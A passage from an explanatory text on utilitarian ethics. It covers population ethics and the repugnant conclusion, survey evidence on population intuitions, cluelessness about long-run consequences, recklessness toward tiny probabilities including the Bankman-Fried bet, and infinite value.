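Three well-known alternatives to the total view rank A above Z. In the formulas, n is the number of people who ever live and wᵢ is the lifetime welfare of person i.

| View | Score | A | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | w₁ + … + wₙ | 1,000 billion | 3,000 billion |
| Average | (w₁ + … + wₙ) / n | 100 | 3 |
| Critical level of 5 | (w₁ − 5) + … + (wₙ − 5) | 950 billion | −2,000 billion |
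| Variable value | f(n) × average | 50 | 2.97 |

On a critical-level view, an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive level, here 5. Variable-value views, which Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, multiply average welfare by a function f that rises with population size but never passes a fixed limit. The table uses f(n) = n / (n + 10 billion). An extra life therefore counts for less as the population grows. Defenders of all three views reject step 1, since A+ scores 2 on the average view, −3,000 billion on the critical-level view and 1.98 on the variable-value view.

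These views have a serious drawback, which Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion. They imply that adding people whose lives are bad for them can be better than adding people whose lives are good. With a critical level of 5, adding one person at −10 lowers the score by 15, while adding ten people at 3 lowers it by 20. The average view gives the same ranking if we start with ten people at 100. Adding the suffering person reduces the average to 90, and adding the ten mildly happy people reduces it to 51.5.

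The variable-value view has the same problem in large populations. If 90 billion people already live at 100, the score is 90. Adding a billion people at −10 reduces it to 89, but adding 100 billion at 3 reduces it to 46.5. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) proves that any view in a large class that includes these three implies the sadistic conclusion if it avoids the repugnant one, provided that inequalities within a fixed group matter less and less as the rest of the population grows.

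A defender of a critical level can reply that both additions make the world worse, so she isn't recommending that anyone create a miserable person. This weakens the objection somewhat. But her view also implies that 1,000 billion people at 4, whose lives are all worth living, are worse than 10 billion people at −90, because the first population scores −1,000 billion and the second −950 billion. And 1,000 billion people at 6 would still be better than A, so her view still implies a version of the repugnant conclusion, with lives slightly better than 5 instead of lives barely worth living. How bad that is depends on what a life at 5 is like.

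Stranger still, the average view implies that if ten people live in torment at −100, adding an eleventh at −90 makes things better because the average rises.

Variable-value views avoid this in small populations, but Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, find a different problem. They assume that humanity has a long and prosperous future. Suppose it will eventually include 1,000 billion people with an average welfare of 100. The function in the table gives a score of 99, so adding someone at 90 makes the world worse, though hers might be an excellent life by today's standards. We can avoid this by replacing the 10 billion in the formula with a larger number, so that the value of extra lives falls more slowly. That number must be at least 1,000 billion if adding someone at 50 is not to make the world worse. But then A scores 0.99 and Z scores 1.5,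 so the view no longer avoids this instance of the repugnant conclusion.

Spears and Stefánsson prove a version of this result for all variable-value views that reject mere addition. Defenders of these views must either oppose adding some very well-off people or accept many cases in which a vast, barely happy population is better than a smaller, flourishing one.

### Only what is better for someone

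Person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favor "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". On these views, A is better than Z if the ten billion people in A would also exist in Z. Their welfare would fall from 100 to 3, and the other people in Z would gain nothing that counts, since they would otherwise never exist.

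If Z contains entirely different people, however, nobody in Z would have been better off under A, because they wouldn't have existed. A person-affecting view then gives us no reason to prefer A, so it avoids the repugnant conclusion only when the populations overlap.

The same problem arises for smaller choices. Suppose a couple can have a child now, with a lifetime welfare of 20, or wait and have a different child with a welfare of 60. Waiting seems better, but it isn't better for either child. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. If adding either child is exactly neutral, both outcomes are as good as having no child, so they are equally good. Defenders of neutrality can say that creating a happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as not creating her, but they still need to explain why the couple should wait.

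Most people also think it would be bad to create someone who will only suffer. Many philosophers therefore accept an asymmetry, on which adding a miserable life is bad but adding a happy one is neutral. They can support it by saying that existing can be worse for a person than never existing, but cannot be better. This is coherent, but it is hard to see why the comparison should work in only one direction.

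### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

These failures have a common source. Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations can meet a short list of modest conditions. A version from 2011 uses five:

- **Egalitarian dominance:** If two populations have the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better. Hardly anyone denies this.
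- **General non-extreme priority:** A slight gain for one person can't outweigh the loss to every large group of people who would fall from very high welfare to very low positive welfare. Someone who always puts the worst-off person first has to deny this.
- **Non-elitism:** A slight loss to one of the best-off people can be outweighed if enough of the worst off gain at least as much and everyone involved ends up at the same level. People who think the best things in life outrank any amount of lesser goods deny this.
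- **Weak non-sadism:** For some number of people with some negative level of welfare, adding them is never better than adding people with positive welfare, however many. Average, critical-level and variable-value views conflict with this.
- **Weak quality addition:** Whoever already exists, we can describe a group of people with wonderful lives and a group with terrible lives such that adding the first is at least as good as adding the second along with any number of lives barely worth living. The total view conflicts with this because it implies the very repugnant conclusion.

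The theorem also assumes transitivity, and that we can get from any level of welfare to any other in a finite number of slight steps. Arrhenius's examples of slight steps are shortening a life by a minute or two and adding a minor pain. A critic could deny that such steps ever take us from a life with art and deep friendships to one of muzak and potatoes, but it is hard to say which lost minute would make the difference.

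Non-elitism is also hard to give up. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, consider a view on which opera is a superior good and ordinary comfort an inferior one. On that view, one extra minute of opera for a single person could justify giving everyone else a life of severe intestinal pain. Weak quality addition may not be the hardest of the five conditions to give up.

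### Adding to people who already exist

Most discussions compare A and Z as if nobody else had ever lived. Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* (2021) that philosophers and economists had no moral reason to restrict themselves to such cases. Every real choice adds people to a world where many have already lived and died.

Suppose that 1,000 billion people at 0 exist whatever we do, and we can add either A or Z. Adding A makes the average 1,000 / 1,010 = 0.99, and adding Z makes it 3,000 / 2,000 = 1.5, so the average view now implies that we should add Z as well. In one of Spears and Budolfson's own examples, *only* the average view goes wrong. Ten people at −10 already exist, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth of a unit. Adding the ten gives an average of −0.5, and adding the 10,000 gives about −0.01. The average view therefore implies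 that we should add the 10,000, while the total view implies that we should add the ten.

Spears and Budolfson prove that a wide range of views imply even the very repugnant conclusion once we allow such unaffected lives. Their main condition, Aggregation, is that any fixed group makes less and less difference to the overall assessment as the number of other people grows. The total, average and variable-value views all satisfy it, along with their egalitarian and prioritarian versions.

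The theorem doesn't apply to critical-level views, which violate another of its assumptions, or to views that give by far the most weight to the worst off, which violate Aggregation. Spears and Budolfson therefore prove a broader result that covers these views. On each of them, creating many terrible lives can be better than creating many wonderful ones if doing so also gives other people one tiny benefit each. Spears and Budolfson conclude that if every plausible view has repugnant implications, we can't use such implications to choose between views.

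Critics can object that the result depends on how well off the unaffected people are. If the existing 1,000 billion people are at 50 instead of 0, adding A gives an average of 50.5 and adding Z gives 26.5, so the average view favors A. The average view therefore favors Z only against certain background populations, while the total view favors it against any. A critic might reasonably think this makes the average view less bad. She could also deny that adding Z to a vast neutral population is as repugnant as choosing Z on its own. Spears and Budolfson assume in their conclusion that it is, but they do not prove it.

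Their result is still a problem for anyone who prefers the average view *because* it avoids the repugnant conclusion. That person's choice between A and Z also depends on how well off unaffected people are, which violates separability. But the result doesn't show that the repugnant conclusion is harmless. If all the available views have terrible implications, the correct view may be one nobody has thought of, or there may be no correct view.

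### Accepting the conclusion

Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö think we should accept the repugnant conclusion, because they trust the principles that lead to it more than our reaction against it. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) lists several reasons to distrust that reaction. We can't picture a population of 1,000 billion, and we are bad at seeing how many small goods add up. When we compare A and Z, we may imagine living in one of them, which biases us toward A. We may also mistake a life that is barely worth living for a bad one, or picture a life that isn't worth living.

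The last of these reasons seems the strongest. A life at 3 is good for the person who has it, and descriptions of muzak and potatoes make that easy to forget. The point about large numbers is weaker, because many people would make the same judgment when comparing ten people at 100 with 1,000 people at 3.

Accepting the conclusion also fits the arguments from rational choice. For example, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber's dominance principles lead to maximizing expected total welfare even when the number of people may vary. Someone who finds those principles compelling has a reason to accept Z even if she can't explain away her reaction to it.

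### Imprecision and circles

Parfit never accepted the conclusion. Late in life he tried to avoid it by arguing that some comparisons are imprecise. Neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius, but it would be odd to say they were exactly equal. Parfit called such things "imprecisely equally good", and this relation isn't transitive. Einstein could be imprecisely equal to Mozart, and Mozart to Niels Bohr, even though Einstein was greater than Bohr.

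At first Parfit thought that worlds with different numbers of people were only imprecisely comparable. After Arrhenius criticized this, Parfit attributed the imprecision to a conflict between values. A move from A+ to a more equal population increases total welfare but makes the best things in people's lives slightly worse. If this conflict makes the two populations only imprecisely equal, the more equal one is not better than A+, so the chain of comparisons no longer shows that Z is better than A, and A can still be better than Z. Parfit admitted that his claim about such a small step "would not be in itself plausible", but he found the repugnant conclusion much harder to believe.

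The first of Arrhenius's two main objections concerns a case where the welfare of the best-off people falls from 101 to 99 and that of the others rises from 95 to 99. The best things in life may improve for the second group by more than they decline for the first. If so, it is unclear what conflicts with the gain in welfare.

Second, a life can contain the best things and still be barely worth living. For example, someone might have sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering. A vast population of people with such lives wouldn't lack art or friendship, so that lack can't make it worse than A. Parfit called such a population "Roller-Coaster Z" and set it aside. But consider an equally large population whose lives are dull but slightly better for the people living them. By egalitarian dominance, this dull population is better than Roller-Coaster Z, so if Roller-Coaster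 Z is better than A, the dull population is too. Parfit's proposal therefore works only if he can also block the argument that Roller-Coaster Z is better than A, and he did not explain how.

Temkin's more radical response is that "better than" may not be transitive. If it isn't, A+ can be better than A, and Z better than A+, while A is better than Z. He thinks the considerations that matter can depend on which two outcomes we are comparing. As with the headaches, this leaves no best option. A person who acted on these judgments would pay a little to move from A to A+, a little more to move to Z, and more again to get back to A.

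### The statement by 29 authors

Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists agreed on three claims without trying to settle these disputes. First, a view can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. Second, the fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent. Third, other features of a view also matter and may be decisive.

The authors include defenders of the total view, such as Tännsjö and Ng, but they say explicitly that they neither endorse nor oppose the repugnant conclusion, and they leave open whether avoiding it is desirable. One can therefore accept their statement and still count the conclusion against the total view, as long as one is willing to compare it with the problems of the alternatives. They quote Parfit, who in 2017 called his earlier reasoning a "mistake" on the grounds that we can't reject strong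 arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

### What people think about populations

Philosophers often appeal to what most people find intuitive. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested such judgments in nine online experiments with Americans. They report 5,776 participants in total, but their recruitment figures add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the number of standard deviations between the average answer and the neutral point. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

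| Experiment and sample | What participants judged | Result | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (474) | The share of extreme happiness needed, against extreme suffering, for a world to be better than nothing | 76% of people, or 75% of each life | 1.50 overall |
| 1b (356) | The same, with mild or extreme happiness and suffering | From 62% to 82% of people | 0.46 to 1.55 |
| 1c (278) | The same, with equally intense mild happiness and suffering | 62% of people, or 60% of each life | 0.93 and 0.77 |
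| 2a (157) | Adding one very happy or very unhappy person to a million neutral people | Better if happy, worse if unhappy | 1.07 and 0.75 |
| 2b (369) | The same, in an empty world or one with 10 billion neutral people | The same, but stronger in the empty world | 0.69 to 1.51 |
| 3a (789) | Populations with equal averages, one ten times as large | Larger if happy, smaller if unhappy | 0.23 and 0.91 |
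| 3b (825) | Populations with equal totals, such as 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 at 40 | The better average, for both happy and unhappy people | 1.21 and about 1.5 |
| 3c (461) | 1,000 people at 100 against 100,000 at 90 or at 50 | The larger group at 90, the smaller when the alternative was 50 | 0.43 and 0.53 |
| 3d (482) | 1,000 people at 100, with or without 1,000 more at 10, 50 or 90 | Usually against adding people at 10 | 0.30 for reflection over intuition |

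In the second pair of experiments, participants thought it good to add a happy person and about equally bad to add an unhappy one, which counts against the claim that people are neutral about creating happy people. The equal weighting is surprising because participants in the first three experiments gave suffering more weight than happiness. Caviola and colleagues suggest that judging a change to a population may be different from judging a whole population.

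Experiment 3c comes closest to Parfit's comparison. Participants still preferred 1,000 people at 100 to a billion people at 50 (d = 0.38). None of the options involved lives barely worth living, but people who reject a billion lives at 50 would presumably reject any number at 1. When Caviola and colleagues asked participants to think carefully instead of following their first reaction, their answers moved toward the total view, though thinking style explained only about 2% of the variation.

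Participants in Study 3d seem to reject mere addition. But deriving Z requires only the weaker principle that adding happy people is good when the original people also gain, and nobody tested that. Participants' judgments also conflicted. They said it was good in general to add happy people who were less happy than average, but opposed it in particular cases. They even preferred adding 1,000 people at −90 to a population already suffering at −100, because this improved the average. Anyone who cites these results against the total view therefore has to explain why she trusts participants' judgments about happy populations but not about miserable ones.

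### Real choices about population

Budolfson and Spears argue that disputes about population ethics matter much less for policy than for theory. One of their examples is climate change. The United Nations projections they use put the world's population at about 10 billion in 2050. If birth and death rates everywhere had immediately moved to replacement levels, it would still be about 9 billion, because so many young people will soon have children. Budolfson and Spears estimate the shift would cut emissions by only about 10%. Governments can therefore do little about the climate by limiting population, whatever they think an extra life is worth. They should also cut emissions about as fast as is politically possible, whether they accept the average or the total view.

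These views can also agree about birth rates. The average view considers the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, including the dead. Suppose that 100 billion past people had an average welfare of 10, and that 100 billion future people will have an average of 50. The overall average is 30. With 200 billion future people at 48, the overall average would be 35.3, so the average view would favor the larger population even though future people would be slightly worse off.

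None of this justifies forcing people to have more or fewer children. Budolfson and Spears point out that birth rates in developing countries closely follow the number of children women want, and that past population policies have sometimes involved serious coercion. Fertility in China had already fallen from about six children per woman to below four in the decade before the one-child policy began.

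The total view doesn't usually imply that a reluctant couple must have a child. If raising one would cost them $300,000, they could give that money to charity and save about 66 lives at $4,500 each. Having the child would be the better option only if the child went on to do a great deal of good for others.

The views disagree enormously, however, about preventing human extinction. Suppose humanity could have 1,000 billion happy lives ahead of it, and a project would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On the total view, the project is worth 10 billion future lives in expectation. Someone who thinks creating happy people is neutral would count only the people alive today, and the project would save about 80 million of them in expectation. Caviola and colleagues mention philosophers who argue that the asymmetry even favors extinction, since the future will contain some miserable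 people and its happy people would count for nothing, though others dispute this. On the average view, the project's value depends on whether future people will be better off than past ones. A utilitarian choosing between this project and malaria nets has to take a position on what an extra life is worth.

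## Unforeseeable consequences and tiny chances of enormous gains

Even a utilitarian who has decided what an extra life is worth must predict the effects of her acts, and most of those effects will come long after her death. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that consequentialists therefore have almost no idea which acts are right, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

### Lenman's argument

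Very small delays can determine who is born. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) gives the example of stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. You both then make the rest of your journeys at slightly different times and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough for a different sperm to fertilize the egg. Everything that child and her descendants do is then partly a result of your stopping.

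MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument roughly like this:

1. Acts that affect who is born usually have enormous consequences that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important acts affect who is born, and so do a great many trivial ones.
3. So the foreseeable consequences of these acts are a tiny part of their actual consequences.
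4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether these acts are right.
6. Hitler's starting the Holocaust affected who was born on a huge scale, so we can't tell whether it was wrong.
7. But we can tell that it was wrong, so consequentialism is false.

J. J. C. Smart thought that remote effects fade like ripples on a pond. Greaves finds this implausible because the number of people whose existence depends on an act grows with each generation.

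An act's unforeseen effects can far outweigh its foreseeable ones, even if each is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose an act does one unit of foreseeable good and has 10,000 later effects, each independently as likely to add one unit as to subtract one. Many of these effects cancel out, but on average their sum will still be about 80 units above or below zero. The act therefore has only a 50.4% chance of turning out better than doing nothing.

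Most consequentialists would therefore reject step 4 and judge acts by their expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out in expectation, even though the actual effects almost certainly won't. In the example, the 10,000 later effects contribute nothing to the expected value, which is +1. The Holocaust was wrong by the same standard because anyone could foresee millions of deaths and had no comparable reason to expect a benefit.

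Lenman objected that this reply relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle gives contradictory probabilities if we apply it without restriction. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book with a single-colored cover from a shelf. Red is 50% likely if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 10% likely if you list ten colors, including red.

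Greaves answers that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. We all use some version of it when we assume that an unfamiliar coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and medical researchers often use one when they interpret trials. The stories about helping and not helping match so exactly that it would be arbitrary to think one more likely than the other.

Lenman also doubted that consequentialists are entitled to use expected value. If they use it because it leads to the best actual results, they are clueless about whether it does. But they don't need this reason, because judging people by what they could foresee makes sense in itself, as the case of Alice and the runaway's bus ticket suggested. Unknown stakes also don't make known ones less important. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that "invisible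 high stakes" don't undermine ordinary judgments of expected value.

### Specific reasons on both sides

Unknown effects are a much bigger problem when we have specific reasons to expect large ones in both directions. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. One of her examples is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. When she wrote, the standard estimate of its cost-effectiveness counted only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevented. But children who survive may have children of their own, while parents may have fewer babies when fewer children die. If the population does grow, there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that is good for the world. The political scientist Emily Clough has raised a separate worry that outside funding for clinics may weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

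These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. But even if Greaves is right about the old lady, the complex cases include many of the choices that matter most to a utilitarian.

Suppose a donation to buy nets is worth +30 if its indirect effects are good and −20 if they are bad. If q is the probability that they are bad, the donation's expected value is 30 − 50q. A donor might think that the evidence allows any q from 20% to 70% but doesn't favor a particular figure, so the expected value could be anywhere from +20 to −5. Her alternative is to help a neighbor, which we'll assume is certain to be worth 2. Nets are better if q is below 56% and worse if it is above, so she can't tell which option is better.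 If the two were tied, raising the neighbor's benefit from 2 to 3 would make helping the neighbor better, but she still couldn't tell.

Philosophers say that such a donor has imprecise probabilities, which they represent as a set of probability functions instead of a single one. "Maximize expected value" no longer tells her what to do, so Greaves considers three ways to extend it:

- **Liberal:** An option is permissible unless some other option is better on every function in the set. The donor may choose either the nets or the neighbor.
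- **Restrictive:** An option is permissible only if no other option is better on any function in the set. Whatever the donor does is wrong.
- **Indeterminate:** Where the functions disagree, there is no fact about whether an option is permissible.

Greaves thinks the indeterminate rule best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable, since picking between two equally good options doesn't bother anyone. But it doesn't help the donor choose. The liberal rule is more practical, and it still rules some things out. If she could also spend the money on herself for a guaranteed benefit of 1, helping the neighbor would be better on every function, so she may not spend it on herself. If buying nets were the only alternative, though, she could. Utilitarianism might then demand much less of rich people than Singer supposed, because nobody can predict what their donations will do in the long run.

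One could instead insist that a rational person always has a best guess. If the donor settles on 45% for q, the nets are worth 7.5 and she should buy them. If a friend with the same evidence settles on 60%, the nets are worth 0 and the friend should help the neighbor. Neither can show that the other is mistaken, so what each should do under utilitarianism depends on a hunch. This is uncomfortable, but people rely on such hunches all the time. Greaves points out that choosing a job, having children and going to war raise the same problem, and we usually think that someone who is paralyzed by every such choice has a disorder.

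Another proposal is to ignore the people we are clueless about. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop two versions. In the first, we set aside everyone for whom we can't tell which option is better and decide by what is best for the rest. In the second, we look for the largest groups of people about whom we are not clueless and decide by what is best for them. A donor could then buy the nets for the sake of the children who will sleep under them. Kollin and colleagues accept that both versions can rank options in a circle, but argue that a suitable extension to series of choices prevents anyone from exploiting this. The first version also violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out better whatever happens. A utilitarian will also worry that the proposal ignores future people, who matter just as much when we can't predict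 how we will affect them.

Consequentialists can also admit that we are mostly ignorant of the consequences of our actions but deny that this counts against their theory. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to skepticism about the external world, since even if we could know nothing about such a world, it might still exist. Joe Slater (2026) adds that we could still judge imaginary cases that are stipulated to have no further effects, though he doesn't expect many people to find these replies satisfying. The replies defend utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness, but they don't help someone decide where to send her money.

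Rival theories have much of the same problem. In slides for a talk, Greaves wrote that it is "just as bad" for other plausible theories, because they all give consequences some weight. That is true of the choice between charities, where even a person with Scheffler's prerogative has to estimate the good she could do for others. It is less true of the sheriff's case, because a deontologist can know that framing an innocent man is wrong without predicting who will be born in the 22nd century.

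Constraints against causing harm can even make the problem of unforeseeable consequences worse. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that if causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, the harms and benefits that follow from driving to the shops no longer cancel out. Almost any trip will change who dies in future accidents, so it seems we should stay at home. A deontologist can naturally reply that constraints cover only harms we can connect to an act in some foreseeable way, but then has to say which connections count.

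### Accepting a little more risk each time

Maximizing expected value also leads to strange choices when we know all the probabilities. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a slightly lower chance that the ticket works. If each trade multiplies the chance by 0.9, it multiplies the expected number of years by nine.

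| Trades | Chance that the ticket works | Happy years if it does | Expected happy years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 billion | 3.5 billion |
| 100 | 0.003% | 10¹⁰⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁹⁵ |

Each trade looks good, yet someone who accepts all hundred will almost certainly die that night. If each trade is made safer, it just takes more trades to reach the same result. In Beckstead and Thomas's own version, each trade lowers the chance of survival by just 0.1%, and after 50,000 trades that chance is below one in 10²¹.

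They show that every theory of how to value risky options must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory ranks an arbitrarily tiny chance of some enormous gain above a certain benefit, however good. On a timid theory, a slightly lower chance of success is sometimes not worth accepting, no matter how much the prize grows. Someone who rejects both must give up transitivity and say that each trade is an improvement although the last ticket isn't better than the first.

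The total view is reckless when combined with expected value, because extra happy lives can add good without limit. Many rival views have the same problem. Giving priority to the worse off, or caring about equality as well as welfare, doesn't automatically limit how good an outcome can be. A deontologist who is free to choose between two charities also has to decide whether a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people is better than saving one person for certain.

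### The price of caution

The simplest way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. If 10 billion happy years take you very close to the limit, the next 10 billion add almost nothing, and at some point you can reasonably refuse the devil. But suppose you must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If you are close enough to the limit, the extra second matters more than all the extra years, so you should choose the first toss. Distrust of tiny probabilities doesn't explain this choice, because the chances are even in both tosses.

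A limit also makes what we should do now depend on things we can't affect. If enough wonderful lives have already existed in distant galaxies, the world is close to its maximum value, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would barely improve it. Beckstead and Thomas add that a limit can also favor long shots. In their example, historians in a utopia are nearly certain that past generations flourished too. The people there can either give everyone a modest benefit or take an option that helps only a few, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true and the past was horrible. If the past was good, the world is already near its limit and benefits add little value, so the second option can come out better.

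Another strategy is to ignore very small probabilities, but every outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of a huge number of slightly different lives, each with a minute probability, and we can't ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version that ignores only the unusually good and unusually bad outcomes, except to break ties. This version still needs a cutoff, so a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that falls just below the cutoff is worth less than a chance just above it of creating one.

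Ignoring small risks can also do serious harm when many people do it. If a million drivers each disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, about one person will die. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to dismiss efforts to protect the distant future as long shots without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He also thinks it would be naive to give such efforts priority over everything else if their chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

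A further argument against timidity uses only moderate probabilities. Suppose a rescue has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. It seems much better to change it so that it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller one by one. After 1,000 changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and the remaining 0.1% saves nobody. If a timid theory implies that no number of extra lives can justify lowering the chance of saving anyone from 10% to 9.9%, it also implies that at least one of these changes is wrong. Yet each change only means saving one fewer person in the 0.1% case, in exchange for an enormous and far more likely gain.

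In 2022, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson drew the bolder conclusion that we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He argued that people who reject fanaticism must either rank structurally identical gambles differently or treat minute differences in probability as decisive. Their choices may also depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Someone might know that she would prefer the long shot whatever archaeologists discovered, yet have to reject it until they reported their findings.

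### Why recklessness isn't safe either

Recklessness conflicts with other principles that seem just as secure. In the St. Petersburg gamble, you toss a coin until it lands heads. You get 2 units of value if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than anything you could win from it, so whatever you win, you should want to exchange it for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that the same thing happens on any reckless theory that accepts transitivity and a very weak dominance principle, even if it doesn't use expected value.

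They also show how someone who doesn't believe in recklessness can still be required to act recklessly. Many philosophers treat uncertainty about morality like any other uncertainty, so that someone who is 99% confident in a timid theory and 1% confident in a reckless one should combine the two. If each theory and the person's own preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, and she prefers whatever all the theories favor, then Harsanyi's theorem, with theories in place of people, implies that her preferences must follow a weighted sum of the theories' values. A sum that includes one unlimited term is itself unlimited, so she must be reckless too. She can avoid this by acting on whichever theory she finds most likely, but then she may have to ignore a theory with a 49% chance of being true.

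Our reactions to these cases are weak evidence, because nobody can picture 10¹⁰⁰ years and because an offer like the devil's would, in real life, be a reason to suspect fraud. That makes recklessness somewhat easier to accept in theory. It also gives a utilitarian good reason to distrust anyone, including herself, who claims to know that a project has exactly a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving the future.

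### Double or nothing

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite, about a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of destroying everything. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried raised caveats, such as whether people would have colonized the other planet anyway, but didn't turn the bet down. Cowen asked whether playing repeatedly would end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it wouldn't necessarily, since it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

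Each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. Ten rounds raise it by 22%, but the chance that anything survives is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. All of that expected value comes from the small chance of having 1,024 Earths. No stopping point is best, because one more round always raises expected value by 2%, yet someone who never stops is certain to destroy everything. A utilitarian who maximizes expected value can decide in advance to play ten rounds, but eleven would have been better by her own standard.

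Much of the bet's appeal depends on the total view. Someone who wants to raise average welfare would refuse even the first round, because a second Earth just like ours leaves the average unchanged. So would someone who is neutral about creating happy people, because they see no value in adding the second Earth. But the same kind of bet can involve people who already exist. If a rescuer can either save one million people for certain or take a 51% chance of saving two million, the gamble has the higher expected number of survivors, at 1.02 million. Anyone who would save the greater number, utilitarian or not, has to decide whether to take it.

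FTX later collapsed, and Bankman-Fried received 25 years in prison for defrauding its customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). In March 2024, Judge Kaplan described him as a man who would flip a coin over the survival of life on earth, according to a post quoted by Cowen (2024) in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. The judge also said that the money wasn't Bankman-Fried's to use. The imaginary bet differs in an important way because nobody deceives anyone, and the verdict doesn't tell us whether a utilitarian should take that bet.

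### Infinite value

Bankman-Fried did admit that he was confused about infinity, where he thought the mathematics stopped working. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit. They imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible but can't rule it out. These people might devote nearly all their resources to searching for infinite value forever, instead of building a utopia. In our situation the advice may be less odd, because helping humanity survive and flourish is probably the best way to pursue both finite and infinite value. But the reasons for following it would still be strange. For example, the main reason to give up smoking might be to live long enough for someone to discover how to make you infinitely happy.

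An infinite universe makes it hard to rank outcomes by total welfare, even without gambles. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people, total welfare is infinite, and saving one more life leaves it unchanged. If it also contains infinitely many miserable people, there may be no total. If each happy person counts as +1 and each miserable person as −1, counting them alternately gives a running total of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which never settles. Counting two happy people for every miserable one makes the total grow without limit, although the people are the same. Ranking outcomes by total welfare gives us no reason to count them in one order instead of another.

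A utilitarian can try adding up only the differences an act makes. That works if the act affects finitely many people, so saving a life counts as an improvement again. But if the future never ends and Lenman is right about how far the effects of small acts spread, helping an old lady across the road may change who exists in every later generation, and the differences may have no sum either. Anyone who thinks we have a reason to make the world better faces this difficulty, but someone whose only duties are to keep her promises and not to kill can ignore it, because she can fulfil those duties without adding up consequences.

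## Whether a utilitarian should calculate or follow rules

If people can't foresee most of the consequences of their acts, someone who tries to work out the best act before every decision will often get it wrong. Mill's critics objected that there isn't even time to try. He answered that people have had the whole of human history to learn which kinds of acts do good, and can rely on that knowledge as sailors rely on an almanac calculated before they set out.

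The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) lists four reasons not to decide everything by calculating which act would do the most good. One is that people often lack the information. Another is that getting it can take more effort than the decision is worth, as when someone spends an hour choosing which charity should have her five dollars. A third is that people make mistakes, especially when they are in a hurry or one of the answers suits them.

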